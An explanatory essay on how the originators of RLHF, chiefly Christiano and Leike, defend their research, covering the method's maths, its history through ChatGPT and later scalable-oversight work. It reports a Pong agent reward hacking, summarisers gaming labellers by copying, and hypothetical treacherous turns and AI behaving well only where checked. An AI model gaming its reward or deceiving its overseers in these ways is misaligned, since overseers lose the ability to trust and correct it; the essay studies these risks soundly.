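# How the originators of reinforcement learning from human feedback have defended their research

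## What was the early human-feedback research, and what is held against it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements. People compare a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and the system learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method between 2017 and 2020, first on simulated robots and video games and later on language models. Many of them worked on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its users or developers intend, because they thought advanced AI might be dangerous. Companies have since made RLHF a standard step in turning a raw language model into a product.

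Some people who share the researchers' worries think the early human-feedback research did more to speed up AI than to make it safe. Paul Christiano, who led much of the research, disagrees and gave his reasons in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong.

### The method, step by step

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the method most clearly. The researchers wanted short summaries of Reddit posts. They started with a language model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning, which is further training to imitate examples of good answers (here, summaries that the posters had written themselves). The method then has three steps, which a team can repeat for as long as it can pay for labels.

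First, the researchers collected summaries of each post from the current model and several other sources, and a paid labeller picked the better of two.

Next they trained the reward model, the model that predicts which output a human judge would prefer. It starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with an extra layer that returns a single number, the score, for a given post and summary. Training adjusts the scores to make this quantity as small as possible:

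$$\text{loss}(r_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_0,\,y_1,\,i)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_i) - r_\theta(x,y_{1-i})\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the post, $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the two summaries, and $i$ is 0 or 1 depending on which summary the labeller preferred, so $y_{1-i}$ is the one they rejected. The reward model, whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$, gives a summary $y$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. $D$ is the set of human judgements, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts a difference in scores into a probability.

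Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 1.2 and summary B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the model in effect predicts that a labeller will choose A 69% of the time. If the labeller does choose A, the loss is $-\log 0.69$, or about 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. At a gap of 1.5, the prediction would be 82% and the loss 0.20. If the labeller chooses B instead, the loss is $-\log 0.31$, or about 1.17, and training pushes the two scores towards and eventually past each other. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used an equivalent formula and likened it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win.

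The last step is reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training that makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. The language model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the language model towards whatever scores well. Left alone, this process would drive the model to odd text that happens to please the reward model, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

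$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

$R$ is the reward that training actually maximises. $\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to summary $y$, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the fine-tuned starting model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily drift from that starting model is penalised.

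To continue the example, suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and the model in training is now four times as likely to write summary A as the starting model was. The penalty is $0.1 \times \log 4$, about 0.14, which leaves A with a reward of 1.06. Now suppose that a strange summary C scores 2.0, but the model is some 160,000 times as likely to write it as the starting model was. The logarithm of that ratio is about 12, so the penalty is 1.2 and C's reward is only 0.8. Training will therefore favour A over C, although the reward model gives C the higher score. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It stops the model from collapsing into one way of writing, and it keeps the outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

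Neither formula accounts for what the labeller *ought* to have preferred. The developers knew from the start that if labellers are hurried or easily fooled, the reward model learns to predict their rushed or mistaken judgements.

### What Christiano believed before the experiments

Christiano dates his first post on the subject to 2015 and lists some views he held then and still held in 2023. He thought the simplest plausible route to alignment was for people, perhaps with AI help, to rate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and then to train the model to take highly rated actions. He contrasted this with trying to write down human values formally or to define properties such as "low impact" mathematically.

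He also expected simple versions of the plan to run into trouble, and thought they might be totally unworkable. One reason was that consequences are hard to judge. Another was that an AI might behave well until it is strong enough not to need to (a "treacherous turn"), then do damage too fast for anyone to correct, and its earlier behaviour in training would have given little warning. He did not know whether these problems would become fatal before or after AI had transformed society, including alignment research. Even if they were fatal, he reasoned, many proposed fixes would still involve learning from expensive human evaluations. He expects disagreements about RLHF to stem from disagreements about these premises. That seems right, because a reader who thinks the whole approach hopeless will get very little from the rest of his defence.

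He expected the simple version to fall short, but he built it in the hope that a working system would draw people to work on fixing its deeper problems. Before 2017, he says, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to, and many alignment researchers, thought that training AI on costly human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they took no interest in those problems.

That recollection dates from 2023, when he had a reputation to defend, so earlier evidence is useful. Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, an early essay by Christiano, supports his main point. He takes the example of a system that answers questions. People could train it to imitate human answers, but it would then learn to answer as people do even where another approach would work better. They could instead rate its answers, but the answers change as the system learns, so they would have to keep supplying new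 ratings. He suggested training an evaluator alongside the system to predict the ratings, and he already wondered whether comparisons would work better than absolute scores. He wrote that the expense of human interaction was holding back research on controlling AI, and that existing techniques were not yet good enough. The essay is undated, but the remark about techniques suggests that he wrote it before the 2017 experiments. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, a grant listing for the Future of Life Institute, also reports that Christiano's doctoral project at Berkeley started from the worry that human control becomes more limiting and more expensive as AI improves.

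The idea of learning goals from people predates Christiano's work. In an interview with TIME, he credited a community of researchers, especially in robotics, who had worked on it in much simpler settings. He and his colleagues cite a long line of such work and describe their contribution as scaling it up to modern deep learning.

### The 2017 paper

Christiano started full time at OpenAI in 2017. He considered a cheaper experiment in which an algorithm with a known goal would replace the human judge. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that using real people from the start would be more compelling. OpenAI and DeepMind produced the resulting paper together, with Jan Leike of DeepMind as second author.

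The team took eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games on which reinforcement learning already worked well, and hid the score from the agent so that it could learn the goal only from human feedback. Contractors read one or two sentences about the task, then watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better. They took three to five seconds per answer on average. Their answers were used to train a reward model while the agent trained against it, and the contractors saw new clips as the agent changed.

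On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with full access to the true score. Atari games were harder, but with 5,500 comparisons the agents learned substantially on most of them. They beat a standard algorithm at the driving game Enduro, because contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, but never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious scoring formula, with 900 comparisons in under an hour. These results with real people come from single runs, and an author supplied the feedback on two of the robotics tasks, so the exact curves are less reliable than the general finding.

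Human feedback had become about as cheap as computing time, which bears on the "impractical" objection. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or some 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly 25 dollars of computing for an Atari run.

They also reported that when they collected all the comparisons at the beginning, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. This is an early case of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure.

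### From a failed prototype to ChatGPT

Christiano wanted to move to language models immediately. In mid-2017, with help from OpenAI researcher Alec Radford, he built a prototype using LSTMs, the kind of network that preceded transformers. It did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had planned to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018 and to prototype something more ambitious by the end of that year. He says both schedules were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

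Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, had more conviction about language. He wanted to start with RLHF and move on to debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In 2018 he started a larger team, whose first published result was *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The team applied RLHF to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For simple matters of style, it worked with very little data. After training on 5,000 human choices, each picking the best of four continuations, people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 86% of the time.

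The method worked less well for summaries. After training on 60,000 human choices, the models had become what the researchers called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source and skipped irrelevant openings. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts. The researchers did not consider this a triumph, because they had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. They also suspected that some labellers were just checking for copied text because it is quick to check. On Reddit summaries, labellers picked the same option as the researchers 46% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and random guessing would have produced 25% agreement.

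Irving later left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team. Under him, Stiennon and colleagues worked on improving the labelling. They collected comparisons in large batches, trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their agreement with the researchers, which reached 77% on choices between two summaries. Labellers now preferred the output of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written summary 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had only imitated examples. Part of the advantage came from the trained models writing longer summaries, but the largest model kept most of its lead after a correction for length. Christiano has described this follow-up as polishing the result until it seemed ready for production.

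Some of the team then put RLHF into production. Ryan Lowe came to lead this work, which became a separate team. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Leike took over. Christiano told TIME that he mainly wanted to return to theory, though it mattered somewhat that a number of his collaborators were leaving at about the same time to found Anthropic. The production work led to InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes it, and lists Lowe and Leike as team leads and Christiano still as a co-author. About 40 contractors wrote model answers and ranked outputs, mostly for prompts that users had typed into OpenAI's interface, and the team used this data to train GPT-3 in the three steps above. Labellers much preferred the new models. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had also trained with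 RLHF.

### The charge, and who answers it

A raw language model is hard to sell because it has learned to continue web pages, so it may ignore an instruction, make up facts or produce abuse. RLHF made these failures less common. Critics say that people who feared powerful AI thereby removed one of the main obstacles to selling it. ChatGPT followed, then money and talent, and the critics argue that dangerous systems will arrive sooner as a result, with less time to prepare for them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this to Christiano in person (Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*). He said that RLHF helped to train ChatGPT, which made AI front-page news, and that the extra investment must run to billions of dollars, and he asked whether the work had been worth it.

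A *capability externality* is progress in what AI can do, or in how well it sells, that comes as a side effect of safety research. The *counterfactual effect* of the research is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the researchers had done something else. A capability externality can be large even when the counterfactual effect is small. If another team would have shipped the same method six months later, the originators brought its use forward by six months, however much money it earned.

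Calling the method's usefulness a "side effect" is slightly generous, since the early papers did not treat it as an accident. Christiano and colleagues called their results a step towards practical applications in the real world, and Ziegler and colleagues thought that learning rewards for language was key to making reinforcement learning both practical and safe. Stiennon and colleagues also gave safety as a motive, writing that they did the work partly because of longer-term concerns about misaligned AI. The researchers can hardly say that they never expected the method to be useful, and Christiano does not say so. He disputes how much difference its usefulness made and whether it depended on his team.

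Four of the people in this history matter most to the defence:

- Paul Christiano led the 2017 project and later the language-model team, and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.
- Jan Leike worked on the 2017 paper from DeepMind, was lead author of *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which made learned rewards into a general research programme, and ran OpenAI's alignment team from 2021.
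- Geoffrey Irving built the team that first applied the method to GPT-2, and saw it as the way to debate.
- Dario Amodei managed Christiano at OpenAI, co-wrote the papers of 2017, 2019 and 2020, and went on to co-found Anthropic.

Christiano's post of January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, is the fullest defence any of the originators has written. He says he still stands behind his reasons for doing the early research, from 2017 to 2020. He does not think that improving RLHF automatically counts as alignment work, and he wants each project to show that it addresses a failure that matters.

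## Did harder alignment research need it as a first step?

Christiano's main argument for the early work is that researchers cannot make much progress on the harder parts of alignment until somebody has built the basic solution and seen where it fails. This justifies his team's work between 2017 and 2020 only if later research depended on having RLHF that early, because Christiano also believes that somebody would have built it eventually.

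### Why build the simple version first?

In 2016, a researcher who wanted to study how an AI might learn to mislead the people who judge it would have had to convince funders and colleagues that training AI on human judgements would not fix the problem. Nobody had yet trained a capable system that way, so nobody had seen the problem, and the AI systems of the day misbehaved in many simpler, unrelated ways. Christiano thinks most audiences find this kind of argument unconvincing. He would rather solve real problems one at a time, which he says is how most fields work.

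He also thinks alignment researchers overestimate how much they can settle by argument alone. They can reason about which failures RLHF will eventually run into, but he expects them to learn more by building and studying the system. He thinks the uncertainties are huge and the safety community takes weak arguments too seriously.

A working system also helps researchers choose what to study. Christiano says that a lot of older alignment work addresses problems that RLHF already solves and ignores the important ways RLHF fails. Much of that work would be necessary only if learning from people took an impractical number of judgements. In the 2017 experiments, a few thousand comparisons were enough for most of the Atari games, so researchers had less reason to look for ways around human feedback and more reason to study what would go wrong with it.

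This is the strongest part of the argument, because an experiment answered a question people had been guessing about. But it does not justify everything that came later. The cheaper experiment that Christiano first considered, with an algorithm in place of the human judge, would also have shown roughly how many comparisons an agent needs, if less persuasively. The team also went well beyond showing that the method was practical, polishing it until it seemed ready for production.

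Christiano also defends building things because it teaches skills that theory does not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, often dismisses plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano answers that some of these plans are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human raters, and that engineers get complex things to work by taking small steps and fixing what goes wrong. He fears that if alignment researchers avoided every problem whose solution might make AI useful, they would be badly out of practice when they had to implement something that mattered.

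That is a fair point against people who would do no engineering at all, but a critic of RLHF need not hold that view. Researchers can also learn to run large experiments by working on projects that do less to improve a product, and Christiano does not show that RLHF taught them anything they could not have learned elsewhere. His stronger claim is that the more ambitious alignment proposals use the same components as RLHF.

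### What debate and its relatives share with RLHF

RLHF relies on people's unaided judgement, so it works only while they can tell good work from bad. Several proposals extend it with *scalable oversight*, methods that help people judge AI work too difficult for them to judge alone. One is debate, which Irving intended as the next step. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, AI assistants answer those, and the person combines the answers. The AI then learns from the combined answer and becomes a better assistant for the next round. In recursive reward modelling, people judge an AI's work with help from other AIs they trained earlier on easier tasks.

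All these methods learn from expensive judgements, as RLHF does. A team that wants to train debaters still has to collect verdicts from people and turn them into a training signal that covers cases people haven't judged. Christiano says he started with RLHF because his team could not have implemented anything fancier at the time. He thinks debate and recursive reward modelling are plausible ways of aligning systems that are "mildly superhuman".

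The proposals depend on RLHF a little less than this suggests. A person with AI assistants can also write example answers for an AI to imitate, and this supervised fine-tuning needs no reward model. The proposals need some affordable way to learn from costly human work, such as RLHF or supervised fine-tuning.

In his February 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike described recursive reward modelling as a series of levels. Level one is plain RLHF on tasks that people can judge reliably. Level two covers tasks that people can judge reliably only with help from an assistant trained at level one. His example is a large piece of software. A reviewer will probably miss subtle bugs in it, but if an assistant points to a line and an input that makes it fail, the reviewer can check the claim. Level three needs assistants from level two, and so on. If scalable oversight will work this way,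 it does build on RLHF.

Leike also drew a graph to show that he expects plain RLHF to start failing when tasks become too hard for people to judge. As AI improves, it can attempt harder tasks, but people do not get better at judging them.

He acknowledged that, at the upper levels, developers will find it hard to know when to trust an assistant whose work they cannot check directly. An AI may also become better than they are at recognising which level a task belongs to. It could then behave well only on the tasks people can check.

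### Leike's case for building on RLHF

Leike had made a broader case in his December 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. OpenAI's approach at the time was to perfect RLHF, use AI to help people evaluate AI, and eventually have AI do alignment research.

He gave five reasons for optimism. One was that AI had, by luck, developed in a favorable direction. A few years earlier, the likely path to powerful AI had seemed to be agents that learned from scratch in games, and these would have known little about human values. Language models are a better starting point. His team also had a modest goal, which was only to align a system capable enough to make more progress on alignment than people could. He thought that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, that his team could make measurable improvements to its methods step by step, and that language models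 would become capable enough to do useful research.

Christiano mainly wanted RLHF to produce a working system whose failures researchers could study and repair. Leike also sees it as the first of several steps that end with AI doing most of the research, so his case depends heavily on the claim about evaluation. He repeated that claim to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, and said that it holds for alignment research too.

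In many fields, judging a result is easier than producing it. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and people choose between smartphones they could not build. Leike accepts that there are exceptions, including some in cryptography. He is also less optimistic about AI help with philosophy than with technical research, because he can easily picture an AI writing a charismatic manifesto that persuades people and is very hard to refute. He doubts that preventing the worst kinds of misalignment requires solving many new philosophical problems, but if it does, his plan will be weakest on those problems, because mistakes there are the hardest to notice.

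By July 2023, Jan Leike described RLHF as a method that researchers would need to move beyond. He told the podcaster Daniel Filan, in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that it "just won't scale" because it assumes that people understand in detail what a system is doing. He called scalable oversight a natural continuation of RLHF, and expected that whatever finally aligned a superintelligence would look quite different from either.

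A similar view of RLHF as temporary appears in the discussion of a post by Ajeya Cotra, an AI-risk researcher, which argued that training on human feedback alone would probably lead to an AI takeover. A reply there says that many of the safety researchers who worked on human feedback, Christiano included, agreed with her about that, and gives three reasons why they did the work anyway:

- The alternatives were worse. Developers could have trained AI entirely on automatic rewards, such as winning games or proving theorems, and waited for it to become clever enough to be helpful. Safety researchers wanted to move the culture of AI companies away from this.
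- Researchers need human feedback to work fairly well before they can test debate, recursive reward modelling and other strategies that build on it.
- Human feedback provides a realistic baseline. Without one, nobody can tell whether a more elaborate scheme is an improvement.

The reason about baselines is a useful addition to Christiano's case. Honest answers from a debate-trained model mean little until somebody has checked whether plain RLHF would have produced the same answers for less money. The reason about culture has become less convincing, because since 2024 developers have trained reasoning models heavily on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. They still use human feedback, but they have moved a long way back towards automatic rewards.

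The same reply says that safety researchers should not spend much more time refining plain human feedback, for instance by reducing the number of labels it needs. On that view, the early work was worth doing because it let people move on to other work, so its value depends heavily on how well that later work went.

### What the later experiments needed

The same team made the first big attempt to move on to harder alignment research. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) picked a task that people cannot judge quickly, since a labeller would have to read a whole novel to know whether a summary of it was any good. They split the task up by having a simple program cut each book into short passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of its own summaries until only one was left.

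If a long novel yields 450 passages and the model combines a dozen summaries at a time, the 450 summaries become 38, then four, then one. At every stage, labellers saw a text short enough to read and either wrote a summary of it or chose between two that the model had written. Wu and colleagues used these comparisons much as Stiennon and colleagues had. They estimated that without the splitting, each data point would have cost over 50 times as much.

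The model produced plausible summaries of books with hundreds of thousands of words, but only about 5% of its summaries matched the quality of human-written ones. It often left out important details or missed the broader context. For Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, one of the test books, the best human summary followed him from school in Hawaii through law school, marriage and the Senate to the presidential campaign, while the model's best summary began with his election and went through the events of his presidency. The version trained with reinforcement learning still did significantly better than one that had only imitated human summaries, and its summaries of short sections improved more as model size increased.

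This experiment did depend on early RLHF. The team reused a procedure it had developed only a year before, and Ziegler and Stiennon, who had been lead authors on the earlier language papers, worked on the experiment for most of its duration. With imitation alone, the team could have run only a weaker version. The task was unusually convenient, because every part of summarising a book is itself a summarising task. Wu and colleagues say nobody yet knows how many natural tasks divide up so well.

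For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), OpenAI researchers trained a model to point out flaws in summaries and showed its criticisms to labellers who were looking for flaws themselves. With this help, the labellers found more flaws in about the same time. Most of the criticisms they wrote drew on one of the model's, and they made further edits to only 15.3% of those. They also rated the summaries lower, which suggests that the extra criticisms changed their opinion of the work. The help led to the biggest gains in finding minor flaws and omissions, and to modest gains in finding inaccuracies.

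It is hard to measure whether this kind of help works on the tasks that matter, because the test tasks should be real and too hard for people to judge alone, yet the experimenters need to know the right verdict. In his talk, Leike recommended a method that the critiques project had used. Researchers take a real answer, make a second version with a deliberate flaw, and show an evaluator only one of the two, sometimes with AI help and sometimes without. They know where the flaw is, so they can count how often people find it.

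The critiques project tried this on summaries by an AI, summaries by people, and human summaries with a planted flaw. Labellers found more flaws with help in all three cases, though Leike called the effect subtle. He agreed with members of his audience that planted flaws can be too easy to find, and that an evaluator might notice signs of tampering instead of the flaw.

In the critiques project, the researchers trained their critic to imitate criticisms that labellers had written. This is supervised fine-tuning, so they could have done it even if the reward model had never existed. RLHF did give them a reason to do the work, because the earlier projects had shown how easily hurried labellers make mistakes, and critics could make future feedback more accurate.

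Two later OpenAI papers differ in the same way. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used a weak AI to stand in for a human supervisor and a strong AI to stand in for a superhuman system. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model roughly at GPT-2's level, and GPT-4 became more accurate than the weaker model. When they added a training term that favored confident answers, even ones that contradicted the weaker model's labels, GPT-4 performed close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks.

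GPT-4 did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, which is what a reward model does. The researchers concluded that methods like RLHF might scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. Most of this experiment had nothing to do with RLHF, and it could not have been run in 2019 because it required a model as strong as GPT-4 for the weak one to teach.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues used RLHF to train OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. When it reviewed code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human reviewers had rated flawless. It sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

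CriticGPT is a good example of what Christiano had hoped for in 2017. RLHF was in wide use, its human judges were making mistakes, and researchers used RLHF to build a model that caught those mistakes. But by 2024, a method invented in 2021 would have worked just as well.

The overlap in researchers between these projects is better evidence for an early start than the methods are. Leike worked on all four, and Jeff Wu, who led the book experiment, also worked on the critiques and on weak-to-strong generalisation. Christiano said that practice builds expertise that carries over to very different proposals, and that seems to have happened here. It is impossible to say how much that experience contributed to the later papers.

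### The case for waiting

In the comments on his 2023 post, Christiano described the argument he finds most compelling against the impact of his work. It is that most of the follow-up research did not work very well at the scale of GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models, so researchers could have waited for other people to build RLHF and meanwhile worked on approaches that suit smaller models.

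He called this his big miscalculation. He had expected debate and decomposition to become interesting with models the size of Curie, the second largest of the four GPT-3 models OpenAI offered to customers, but he was off by a factor of roughly 100.

Outsiders have estimated that Curie had about 7 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for the full GPT-3. If Christiano was counting parameters, his hundredfold estimate implies a model of about 700 billion, four times the size of GPT-3. He may have meant computing power instead. The computation needed to train a model grows roughly in proportion to its parameters multiplied by the amount of text it reads, so if both models read the same text, GPT-3 took about 25 times as much as Curie, which is also a quarter of the hundredfold increase. The book experiment is consistent with his estimate, since it used the full GPT-3 and reached human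 quality about one time in twenty.

The miscalculation weakens Christiano's argument about timing more than his critics' objections do. They say others would have done the work anyway, and he replies that doing it earlier let his team start sooner on the next step. If that step would not work until models were a hundred times larger than he expected, his team spent most of its head start waiting for bigger models.

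The work still gave alignment research some head start. Christiano also says it was good to push people towards a cleaner and more flexible method before they settled on cruder ones. Negative results have some value too, and the team could hardly have learned that decomposition was weak at GPT-3's scale without trying it. But that would justify only a few experiments, not the team's further work to make RLHF ready for products.

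How much this counts against the researchers depends on whether one judges their decision or its outcome. In 2017 nobody had a transformer language model, let alone evidence about how large one had to be to hold a useful debate, so Christiano's guess was not obviously foolish, and a researcher could defend acting on it as sensible. The outcome is harder to defend, because the research that RLHF was meant to make possible arrived later than he had planned, by which time he thinks others would have had their own reasons to build the method.

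A related objection is that the very few people paid to worry about deceptive AI in 2018 should have left RLHF to companies and concentrated on the ways it would fail. Companies were bound to work on human feedback, because to sell AI they have to make it do what customers like. Christiano would answer that nobody can study those failures convincingly in a system that does not exist yet. That argument is strong for research that needs a capable model but weak for theory, which he himself returned to in 2021.

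### Can the approach reach superhuman systems?

A more basic objection is that training AI on human evaluations cannot work for systems much more capable than people, however much help the evaluators get. RLHF would then be a first step toward methods that also fail for such systems. People who hold this view add that work on RLHF obscures this problem and weakens what should be a firm consensus among people worried about AI.

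Christiano concedes that if this is right, it would be a powerful argument against RLHF, largely because most of the benefits would not be real. His claims about shared machinery and useful practice all assume that debate, amplification or something like them has a fair chance of working.

He thinks it does, and he finds the case against it weak in three places. One is timing, because almost all the arguments for failure apply to systems beyond human level, and it is unclear how far beyond. If the trouble starts well above human level, there may be time to use capable and fairly trustworthy AI to work on it.

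Another is deception. Critics expect AI systems to learn to behave well in training while pursuing other goals, even if developers take simple precautions. Christiano regards this as an open empirical question. He says the existing arguments make it plausible but cannot justify putting its probability at 90% rather than 50%. The difference matters for his defence. If, to simplify, RLHF is beneficial only when such deception does not occur, the research is worth five times as much at 50% as at 90%, because the chance of getting the benefits is 50% rather than 10%.

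He also thinks the critics underrate how far researchers might fundamentally improve RLHF. He mostly has in mind better feedback from people and AI working together, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a system misbehave and then train it on them. This is his least satisfying reply, because the critics specifically doubt that such methods can work on systems far beyond human ability.

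Leike's plan faces a stronger version of the same objection. Filan told him that an AI able to do alignment research would have to be creative, plan towards goals and understand misalignment very well, and that this combination sounds dangerous in itself. Filan also asked what would be left for such a system to solve if developers had already made it safe. Leike said that nobody can know in advance which of these skills AI will acquire first. He would give the AI small, well-defined jobs, such as reading a new paper and suggesting the next experiment, and combine the results. The AI would not need long-term goals of its own.

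Filan was not fully persuaded, because deciding what to do next seems to require understanding the big picture. Leike answered that developers could put the broader aims in the instructions, and that people could reward a suggestion for looking promising, without waiting years to see how it turned out. The plan therefore still depends on human judgement of research, and so on the claim that judging research is easier than doing it.

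OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem when it published its approach in 2022. In the text, reposted by the blogger dmm, it conceded that any AI good enough to speed up alignment research might be unsafe to use until it was aligned, and so would be little help with the problem. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares disagreed with the whole strategy, which their co-worker Rob Bensinger described in a post as using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI", but they praised OpenAI for having a plan and saying what it was.

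Some critics of the field's readiness were kinder to RLHF. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes the companies' best guess as taking techniques like RLHF as far as they will go, then using smarter AI to strengthen human supervision. It says RLHF will not scale indefinitely, but that this approach is probably the closest thing to a real plan.

By 2026 Leike had moved to Anthropic and was arguing that alignment increasingly looks solvable. The Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Jan Leike* summarises his argument: developers are doing a pretty good job of aligning existing AI, and if they become confident enough in a system somewhat short of superintelligence, they could use it as an automated researcher and get thousands of years' worth of research done in a few months. Such a researcher would have to follow instructions, so building it would probably depend partly on human feedback,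 but not on the method having arrived in 2017.

The good behaviour of current systems is some evidence for Christiano's side. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for Anthropic staff, says that most current large language models are pretty well aligned. Anyone who expected in 2017 that training on human judgements would fail at once would have been wrong.

However, it is weak evidence about superhuman systems, because people can still check much of what current models do. Leike told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn't solved*, that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode". Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, agreed that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people, and that nobody has yet seen how well today's methods work for that.

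## Did it make aligned systems cheaper to build?

Competing companies have a reason to skip any safety measure that makes their products worse, slower or more expensive. Defenders of RLHF say it helped with this problem because it was cheap. If it costs little to make a system try to do what people want, more developers will do it, including those who rarely think about catastrophic risk. This argument helps their defence because it doesn't depend on debate or any other later method working.

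The extra cost of making a system aligned is its *alignment tax*. Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with it, according to the *alignment tax* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. The first is to get developers to pay the tax, for instance by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. The second is to reduce the tax, either by speeding up work on kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. RLHF is an attempt to reduce it. Ouyang and colleagues warned in the InstructGPT paper that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax, and they called their results good news for RLHF as a "low-tax alignment technique".

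The evidence that RLHF is cheap is fairly good. It is less clear what developers get for the money.

### Leike's three taxes

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike separates three costs that a single word tends to blur together.

A *performance tax* is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. One of Leike's examples is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with cautious safety measures that interfered with some legitimate uses. Two rivals, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer restrictions and became more popular. Leike notes that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

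Researchers usually measure this tax as a drop in test scores. Leike would rather measure how much extra computing the aligned model needs to get back to the original score. If it always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on one task in ten, he puts the tax at 40%, but the correct figure is 30%, because the model would have written one of those four answers anyway.

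A *development tax* is the effort and money that go into aligning a model, including software, labellers, computing and researchers' time. Leike roughly estimates that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that cost does not depend on the model's size, so it can become a smaller share of the total as models grow. For example, $10 million spent on alignment is 10% of the cost of a $100 million model but 1% of the cost of a $1 billion model. But he expects companies to put more effort into aligning their more expensive models.

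A *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay between having a raw model and having one aligned well enough to release. The delay was about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could produce a pretty good model within three months by reusing data and code. He warns against assuming this trend will continue, because the same techniques will eventually stop working on more capable models.

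He thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, where customers who build software on a company's model can easily switch to another supplier. Even a company without competitors would have some reason to avoid the tax, since customers pay less for a weaker model and each day of delay means lost sales.

The performance tax matters much less when AI is doing alignment research, the job Leike most wants it to do. If the computing for this research would normally cost 1% as much as developing the next AI system, a 1,000% alignment tax would raise that to 11%, which a company could still afford. He thinks even a hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable in some cases. RLHF's low performance tax therefore helps chatbot sales more than it helps his long-term plan. Delay would still matter for that plan, because alignment research has to keep up with AI's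 abilities.

### InstructGPT's results

Proponents relied heavily on the InstructGPT paper's finding that labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred the RLHF-trained one 85% of the time, and 71% of the time if GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. Labellers who had supplied none of the training data showed about the same preference, so the models had not just learned the tastes of the labellers who trained them.

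Fine-tuning also took little compute. GPT-3's pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to continue text, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second, sustained for a day.) For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and RLHF took 60, about 1.6% of the pretraining figure. Leike's estimate of 5–20% is higher because he also counts staff, labellers and software.

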